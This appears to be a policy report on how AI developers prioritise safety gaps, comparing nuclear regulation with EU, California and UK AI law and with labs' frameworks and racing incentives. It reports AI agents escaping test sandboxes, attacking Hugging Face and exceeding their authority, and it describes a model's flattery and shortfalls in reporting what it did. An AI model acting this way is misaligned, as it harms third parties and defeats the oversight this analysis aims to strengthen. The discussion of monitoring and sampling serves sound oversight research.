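Lack of resources is a better excuse for leaving a safety gap open when closing it would take a lot of them. Monitoring every model that uses tools takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had to delay training while it extended its monitoring. But checking whether a supposedly sealed sandbox can reach the internet takes almost no work, so Anthropic and its partners can't blame a shortage of engineers for failing to do it before every test.

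However, thin coverage doesn't explain everything. The first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during training runs in May, and training was among the work the company ranked highest. The September incident also involved a research model, and it happened weeks after OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models with tools. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the Hugging Face incident was one of many.

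Developers could reduce the harm from ranking risks wrongly by giving all work a minimum level of protection before adding more to the riskiest. They could block internet access by default, for example, or read a small random sample of transcripts. How much sampling helps depends on how common the problem is. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, so a random 1% sample of agents would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the attackers. Anthropic's July incidents involved only six runs, so a 1% sample of runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can therefore reveal a large group of misbehaving agents that a company didn't expect, but to deal with rare failures the company needs to block the connection or monitor every run.

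## What regulators can require when a gap is found

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves which work to pause in 2026 and what to repair before restarting it. Owners of American nuclear power plants have much less choice. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) look for shortfalls at every plant, and the agency rates how serious each one is and can order a repair or shut the reactor down. AI regulators are new where they exist at all, so this section first looks at how an experienced regulator decides which gaps an operator may leave unrepaired.

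### How the NRC rates a finding

Inspectors following the NRC's manual chapter *Significance Determination Process* (2026) begin with something the operator did badly. Suppose a backup pump won't start because the operator never wrote a proper maintenance procedure. The broken pump is a "degraded condition", but the NRC treats the missing procedure as the finding and rates it by how much risk the broken pump added. Replacing the pump alone doesn't resolve the finding. Similarly, the open internet connection in Anthropic's July incidents would be the degraded condition, and the failure to check the sandbox would be the finding.

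Inspectors set aside minor failures. All other findings get a colour. For many findings, the colour depends on the increase in core-damage frequency, which is the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel overheats and is seriously damaged.

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency per year | NRC's judgement of the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Acceptable, with very low safety significance |
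| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable, but outside the normal range of risk |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Still acceptable, but with much less safety margin |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A second scale measures the chance of a large, early release of radioactive material. Its limits are ten times lower because such a release threatens people outside the plant.

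The rating also depends on how long the fault lasted. Suppose the broken pump adds 4 in 100,000 per year to the core-damage frequency while it is out of action. After one month, the added risk is about 3.3 in a million, which is White. After six months, it is 2 in 100,000, which is Yellow. The NRC counts repair time too, so an operator that takes months to make a repair can get a worse colour.

A finding can be Red without anyone being harmed. Under this approach, the eleven months when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors would count in full, even though the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

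An inspector can settle a Green finding, but a panel of officials reviews anything that may be worse. The operator can argue its case in writing or at a public conference before the decision becomes final, and can appeal afterwards. If it doesn't supply enough information within a reasonable time, the panel decides anyway. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. Staff who want to depart from the published screening guidance, in either direction, must go through a review board and then get a director's approval. A tired reviewer therefore can't dismiss a serious finding alone, whereas Anthropic's reviewers could do so with flagged training environments.

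To save effort, NRC inspectors may also drop an issue if it is unclear whether the operator broke any requirement, finding out would take a lot of work, and the risk would probably be very low anyway. But a Green rating doesn't permit the operator to leave the pump broken, because the operator still has to comply with its licence. The colours help determine how closely the NRC supervises the plant afterwards.

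### The backfit rule

A plant may need an improvement even though its operator did nothing wrong, for example if new research shows that floods are more likely than its designers thought. A "backfit" is a new requirement that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved, and it can cover equipment, design, procedures or staff organisation. *Backfitting* (10 CFR 50.109), a federal regulation, limits when the agency may do this.

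Normally the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the cost. It considers the price of installation, lost production during the work, any radiation exposure of employees, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so create new risks. It also considers how much work the change would create for NRC staff.

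The cost test doesn't apply if the plant is breaking its licence, the NRC's rules or its own written commitments, or if the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public. It also doesn't apply when the NRC redefines what level of protection is adequate. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* confirm that officials don't consider costs in compliance and adequate-protection cases, though they must still document their reasons. In an emergency they can order the change first and write the justification later.

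Suppose a plant's licence requires two working emergency generators:

- One of them breaks. The operator has to restore it, whatever that costs.
- Both work, but the NRC thinks a third would make the plant safer. It has to show that the gain is substantial and worth the money.
- The NRC concludes that the public isn't adequately protected without a third. It has to require one.

The British ALARP rule also combines a limit with a weighing of costs, but the operator must prove that a further precaution would cost far too much for the safety it adds. Under the American backfit rule, the NRC must prove that the precaution is worth its cost, so an operator that has reached adequate protection can wait until the NRC has done so.

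The operator can usually choose how to comply. If the NRC requires a specific method, it may consider cost when choosing it, as long as the method achieves the required protection. The backfit rule gives no number for "adequate protection", so even the NRC leaves its most important limit to judgement.

### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise all its regulations, including by setting stringent thresholds for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun (Executive Order 14300).

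The colour ratings have changed little so far. A revision of the manual chapter in April 2026 moved and reassessed the criteria that separate minor failures from Green findings, but did not change how more serious findings are evaluated. As of July 2026, the backfit rule had not changed since its 2024 amendment.

The NRC proposed larger changes on July 1, 2026, in a 553-page package of 17 measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. For some types of licence, the agency could no longer change an approved design merely to make reactors more alike. Safety assessments would concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC estimates in the proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that the package would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting. The NRC's chairman expected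 the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

A separate proposal would remove the American radiation standard ALARA, "as low as is reasonably achievable", and rely more on explicit dose limits. Power Magazine reports that NRC officials blame ALARA for open-ended and subjective demands at very low doses. Their complaint is reasonable, because an operator can't easily know when it has done enough. But an operator whose doses are already below a fixed limit has less reason to make cheap improvements that would reduce them further. AI regulators will face the same choice if they ever set numerical limits.

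The NRC may also have fewer experienced people to apply whatever rules it adopts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The October 2026 rule in the article's title lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, but it needs staff who can judge the quality of that evidence to do so.

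### What AI laws allow

No AI regulator has the NRC's combination of resident expertise, numerical ratings and power to order repairs. The main legal powers over a general-purpose AI model differ widely.

| Power | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test a model | Yes | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| Require a repair | Yes, with fines for refusing | No | No AI-specific power |
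| Restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, with fines for refusing | No | No AI-specific power |

A duty to report a gap is useful even if the regulator can't order the developer to close it, because customers, journalists and legislators can react to the report. But if the law requires only reporting, a developer may report a dangerous gap and still leave it open.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies that provide these models must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

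The European Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation of a model. Article 93 then lets it request three kinds of action:

- The provider takes steps to comply with its duties under the Act.
- The provider reduces a risk, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.
- The provider restricts, withdraws or recalls the model.

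If a provider refuses a request from the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, for example by building a better monitor, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

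Article 93 allows the Commission to act only where this is "necessary and appropriate", but it contains no cost test like the one in the backfit rule. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Even if the powers had taken effect earlier, it isn't clear how much they would have helped. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market. The research model behind most of the attack had no customers, so the Commission couldn't have recalled it.

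### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act doesn't define an acceptable systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, explains how a company can decide whether a risk is acceptable and show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it.

A signatory must set measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what its models can do, and include at least one tier its model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory can choose other acceptance criteria. It must then judge each risk, and all of them together, with a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

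If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to deal with it before going ahead. It may need to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment to stop from its own policy in February 2026. A company can leave the Code, but it would then have to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

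The weakness is that each company still chooses its tiers and decides what is acceptable. A developer could set its highest tier so far above its current models that it never has to stop. The Commission can question that choice, but it has no published probability of disaster to compare it with. To challenge the choice successfully, it would need enough skilled evaluators to show that the developer's assessment was wrong.

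### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They also have to publish information about their assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk in much the same way as OpenAI's governance framework, and it doesn't set a maximum probability either.

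California's SB 53 gives no state agency the power to order a repair. Suppose a developer finds that its biological-weapons filter misses a third of dangerous questions in Swahili. If its framework promised to test the filter in every major language and the developer never did, the state can seek a penalty. If the framework didn't mention languages, the developer may have broken no promise, even though the gap is just as dangerous.

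*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The evidence can later support better laws. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which safeguards work best, but it does little about a dangerous gap that a company has honestly disclosed and decided to leave open. The report accepts that California should go beyond SB 53 and that it needs stronger evaluation and better incident reporting.

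Ziosi also says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's is SB 315. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Audits would strengthen these laws, because an auditor could look for broken promises that a company hasn't admitted. But an auditor can only report a gap, so someone else would still need the authority to make the company close it.

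### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

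- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

The tier determines which safeguards the model needs. But the documents OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the governance framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

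That answer is most convincing for cyberattacks, since OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework and gave it the highest rating. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework doesn't assess. Loss of control was also the obvious risk to assess after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, so assigning tiers privately might not be enough to comply.

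In mid-September this was a private group's accusation, not an official finding. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost up to $3 million, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour. The embarrassment of losing such a case might matter more to OpenAI than the money.

Even if California wins such a case, other companies may respond by promising less. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's framework because it contained a specific promise to assign tiers. A promise only to "consider relevant risks" would be much harder to check. The NRC handles promises better. It can make an operator keep a written commitment without showing that the benefits exceed the cost, but the operator must also meet requirements it didn't write. California could require every framework to contain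 certain tests and a clear rule for when a company must delay a release.

### What UK committees want

UK regulators have even less power over a known gap. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block a release that poses unacceptable risks. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee adds that developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. The institute can tell a developer about a serious flaw it finds in a model, but it can't require the developer to fix it.

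The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for Growth*, published on November 18. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee listed ten weaknesses in UK safeguards, which concern four broad problems:

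- The UK hasn't defined unacceptable harms or set risk thresholds.
- Public bodies can't insist on access to models, independent checks of developers' claims, or a halt to unsafe work.
- Developers face too few duties to control training and internal use, assess high-risk systems before deployment, report incidents and near misses, or take extra care with releases they can't reverse.
- People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

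The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. These powers would apply during development as well as after release, so they would cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, if the test took place within the regulator's jurisdiction.

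The power to act before release is especially important for models that anyone can download. The committee heard that some models can't reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. If a regulator finds a dangerous gap in one of these models a week after release, ordering its withdrawal may achieve almost nothing.

Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. This gives the decision to people voters can remove. But ministers also want economic growth, and the committee calculates that AI could add up to £400 billion to the economy after ten years. They might accept a small chance of disaster for the same reason a company would, so they should publish the limits they set on risk and the evidence for them.

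The human rights committee proposed one body to oversee AI in every sector, with authority to test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. In *AI & Human Rights*, an article from the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that this body could lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and law, and that developers keep updating AI after release, so there is never a final version to approve. The concern about specialist knowledge is a good reason to let existing health and legal regulators deal with how their sectors use AI. It is a weaker objection to a specialist regulator for the few companies that train the most capable models, because a biological-weapons filter is the same for a hospital as for a law firm.

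### Why AI can't borrow the nuclear bands

A government that adopted the NRC's colour ratings wouldn't know which colour to give most AI gaps, because AI has no agreed equivalent of core-damage frequency. Nuclear engineers agree that damage to the reactor core is a bad event that many different faults could cause. They can model how much more likely each fault makes it, using records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. A weak biological-weapons filter, an agent that deletes files and a stolen copy of a model could lead to very different harms, and nobody has decades of failure records for any of them.

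The bands also require more precise risk estimates than AI researchers can offer. Each is ten times wider than the one below it, which is ample for classifying a faulty pump. But if experts think a gap in a filter adds between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 5,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe, the finding could be Green, Red or anything in between.

A newly published jailbreak can also make an estimate out of date overnight, which seldom happens to estimates for pumps. The NRC measures how much a fault adds to a plant's normal risk, and a reactor may run for decades with much the same design. An AI developer may replace its model every few months, so the normal risk measured six months ago is a poor guide to the normal risk today.

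Even if someone could calculate the numbers, the NRC's bands might be too lenient for AI, just as HSE's limits for individuals would be. A damaged core doesn't always harm the public, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material, but an AI catastrophe would harm people by definition.

A regulator could start with narrower measures. For sandboxes, it could track how often a model reaches a system it has no permission to use, and for filters, the share of days on which a working universal jailbreak is publicly available, which Anthropic has already tried to estimate. Each measure could show whether one company's safeguards were improving, but not which problem was worse overall. The regulator would also need to record how capable the model was, because an escape by a weak model may do much less damage than one by a model that can hack into banks.

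The NRC uses methods other than core-damage frequency for some findings, including separate ones for emergency planning and security, and one based on qualitative criteria. An AI regulator could similarly rate a gap by which safeguards still work. This is cruder than a probability, but engineers can check it. If a sandbox fails but a second barrier keeps the model off the internet, the finding might be Green. It might be White if only a monitor remains, and Red if nothing remains.

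### Public limits or developers' discretion

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that regulators know too little and work too slowly. If the NRC's 255-day target had applied to a finding about Claude Opus 4.6 from the start of February 2026, the decision could have become final in mid-October, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A detailed rule might also require a safeguard that soon stops working, and companies would have to keep paying for it instead of building a better one.

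Slow decision-making by regulators is a stronger reason to give them temporary powers than to leave the whole decision to the developer. A regulator could stop a dangerous test within a day, then take months to decide what permanent repair to require. The backfit rule already allows the NRC to order urgent action before it finishes writing down its reasons.

Developers know more about their models than any government does, but that knowledge is a better reason to trust their estimates of a risk than to trust their choice of a limit. Governments can also loosen limits under political pressure, as the NRC's recent history suggests. But a change to a public limit usually goes through a public process in which opponents can object before it takes effect, while a company can change its own limit, or decline to set one, without asking anyone outside.

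A sensible division of responsibility would resemble the one in the backfit rule. The government would decide what counts as adequate protection and require every developer to provide it, but developers would normally choose how. For example, a regulator could require that no model reach the internet from a sealed test, and let companies decide whether to use separate networks, simulated websites or something better. The regulator could start with requirements like this one, which inspectors can check without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and add numerical limits for particular harms as the evidence improves.

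## How commercial pressure changes the order of work

Until governments decide what counts as adequate protection, developers judge most safety fixes by their own interests, although other people would suffer most of the harm. For example, monitoring a coding agent sold to payment firms might cost its developer $30 million a year and prevent $9 million a year of expected harm. An outage would mainly hurt shops, banks and their customers. If the developer bears only 20% of the loss, monitoring is worth $1.8 million a year to it.

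In this case the company's low share of the harm doesn't change the result of a plain cost-benefit test, because monitoring costs more than all the harm it prevents. The share would matter if the risk were higher. If the chance of an outage were 5% a year, monitoring would prevent $90 million of harm, three times its cost, but only $18 million of that would be the company's own losses. A company that counted only its own losses would buy the monitoring only if it bore at least a third of the harm.

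A low share also changes which repair comes first. Suppose the company's engineers have time either to build the simpler monitor, which prevents $6 million of harm a year, or to fix a billing error that costs the company $2 million a year in refunds. The monitor would save the company only $1.2 million a year, so the billing error comes first, even though the monitor prevents three times as much harm. The manager can make this choice without being callous, because only the $1.2 million and the $2 million appear in her budget.

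### What raises the company's share

Courts can raise a company's share of the loss by making it compensate the people it harms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The claims allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. But a victim has to show that the company caused the harm, and the company has to have enough money to pay. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Liability is therefore least effective for the catastrophes that developers' frameworks mainly address.

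New safety laws could accidentally lower the share if following them protected a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to prevent this. The legislation he proposed on November 30 would keep companies liable for harm even when they had met the new requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a good idea because rules can't cover every gap, and a company that stays liable has a reason to look for the ones they miss.

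An insurer can charge the agent company a yearly premium for the risk of a lawsuit. If it covers $1 billion of the company's losses and estimates a 0.5% yearly chance of an outage, it expects to pay $5 million a year. Monitoring that removes 90% of the risk could then cut the premium by about $4.5 million, a saving the manager would see in this year's budget. But the insurer needs a decent estimate of the risk to set the premium this way, and it will cap its payout for a disaster.

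Customers can demand compensation in their contracts or buy from someone else. This protects a bank that uses the agent much better than it protects people with no connection to the developer, such as those who might catch an engineered virus.

Damage to a company's reputation can hurt it more than the incident that caused it, since customers, investors and staff may leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company's shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in how US companies develop AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Staff can apply pressure too. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused some of its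 work in August. Its heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left.

But a failure hurts a company's reputation only if people hear about it. A company worried about its reputation may fix an embarrassing but harmless chatbot answer before a dangerous gap that no journalist knows about.

### Release dates and testing

The evidence that release dates shorten safety testing comes partly from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The best-known of these, in the Financial Times in April 2025, relied on unnamed people who knew about the testing. They may well be right, but outsiders can't check how long testers had with each model or what they left out.

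In April 2025 OpenAI said that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. Experts still carry out slower studies, which can include laboratory work, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automated tests can run 10,000 questions through a model overnight, but they only measure what somebody thought to test, and OpenAI had no test for the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

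Even a deadline set by a safety policy can leave too little time for thorough testing. Anthropic dropped its three-month evaluation deadline because it forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. A company can allow more time more easily when it set the deadline itself than when a competitor is about to launch.

Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how long a company thinks it can wait when its competitors don't have to. He wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Competition is the obvious explanation for asking everyone to wait at least four times as long as Anthropic does, though there may be other reasons for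 starting with a shorter wait, such as learning what to do with the time.

### Engineers and computing power

Safety work needs the same engineers and computers as product work. According to Anthropic's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to force through work that requires sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This admission is unusually good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent such a conflict in its own policy.

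Computing power was also scarce at OpenAI when it expanded its monitoring. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led the company to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026. A company that is turning away customers could immediately sell the computing power its monitors use, so monitoring costs it those sales as well as the electricity. This gave OpenAI a clear incentive to cut its monitoring to serve more subscribers, though there is no evidence here that it did.

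Companies can also move people into safety work. By the end of November, dozens of technical staff at Anthropic had taken on work in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to join them, according to InfoCom. The company had already moved 150 engineers in the spring. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total shows little about how serious the issues were, but it suggests there was plenty of useful work for engineers to do.

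Moving many staff to safety work may not be enough if the rest of the company speeds up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of this. If safety staff had doubled over the same year and each person's output had stayed the same, safety work would only have kept pace with the faster development.

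### Safeguards that make the product worse

A safeguard can also cost a company money by making its product less useful. Suppose a coding agent runs into a locked folder in 100 tasks, of which 80 can be finished in a permitted way without the folder and 20 can't. An agent that always stops to ask for help never breaks the rules but annoys its users unnecessarily 80 times, whereas one that always looks for a workaround finishes those 80 tasks but may break into something it shouldn't in the other 20.

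OpenAI described a trade-off of this kind when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a tension between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones.

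Users see agents give up on tasks every day, but most never see one exceed its authority. A company that trains its models on user complaints will therefore tend to get persistent agents. Better training may reduce both faults at once, but until it does, someone has to decide how many unfinished tasks to accept in order to prevent one break-in.

### A model of the race

A company may also lower its standards because it expects its rivals to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes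 a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the n teams choose their safety levels before anyone knows how capable they are. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, each chooses:

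s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, it rises to 75%. If e were 0.5, two teams would both choose full safety.

The teams are less safe when everyone knows how capable each team is. The leader can take some precautions and stay ahead, but if it takes too many, the second team will cut its own safety and overtake it. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

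These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The race has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what happens later.
- Safety always slows a team down and never helps it.
- No government, court, customer or employee punishes a careless team.
- The teams can't make an agreement that each can check.

None of these assumptions fully holds for real AI companies. They release models every few months, and several companies can make money at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, so a company can cause harm without winning anything. Customers also prefer agents that don't delete their files, so some safety work helps a company compete.

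The model still helps explain why small leads are dangerous. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which leaves a developer determined to stay ahead little time to spend on safety. An agreement would help, and at a staff meeting in September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui's account of the meeting relies on a Bloomberg report, so it is weaker evidence than a public statement. The companies would also need to share information about their safeguards, because none of them will keep to an agreement if they think the others are cheating.

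### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to change its safeguards in response to a rival. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, but only if:

- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
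- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's strict filters may do little to stop attackers while still blocking honest biologists. But the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

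The conditions become easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 30%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 40% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the change would add little to the overall risk, because attackers already have the rival's model. If the rival's filters stopped 90%, both conditions would be much harder to meet, but OpenAI would have less reason to use the clause.

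The duty to announce the change is the best part of the clause, because it would expose OpenAI to criticism when it lowered its standards. But rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without such an announcement. The Safety Advisory Group's ordinary reviews also take rivals' models into account, and the framework doesn't apply the clause's three conditions to those reviews.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

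Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

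The argument is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would take the lead in its place, and every company is likely to believe this about itself. The argument also leaves out some benefits of pausing. As GovAI points out in its analysis, a leading company that stopped and explained why would give governments a strong reason to act.

The new policy replaces the commitment to pause with an appendix that describes three scenarios. In these scenarios, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example because it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

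| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
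| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. The first commitment also lasts only as long as the lead does, much as the leading team in the model is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but would decide at the time. It also expects it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

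Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the time came to keep it, and its policy had always allowed revisions, so critics are not strictly right to say it broke the promise. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive, and other people can't safely rely on one that a company can withdraw by rewriting a document once the cost becomes clear.

The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression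 that the commitment was binding and didn't correct people who believed it.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the Risk Reports. But they became more positive after studying it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Using the escape clause instead would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to commitments the company wouldn't follow.

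This is a good argument for dropping a false promise, but it doesn't rule out smaller promises that Anthropic could keep. Williams and Freund suggest that it commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. This would directly address the competition for engineers, and Anthropic would have much less excuse to abandon it because of a rival's behaviour.

They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction. His November proposal would let authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would restore much of what Anthropic dropped in February and apply it to its competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on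 whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

### The AI Safety Index

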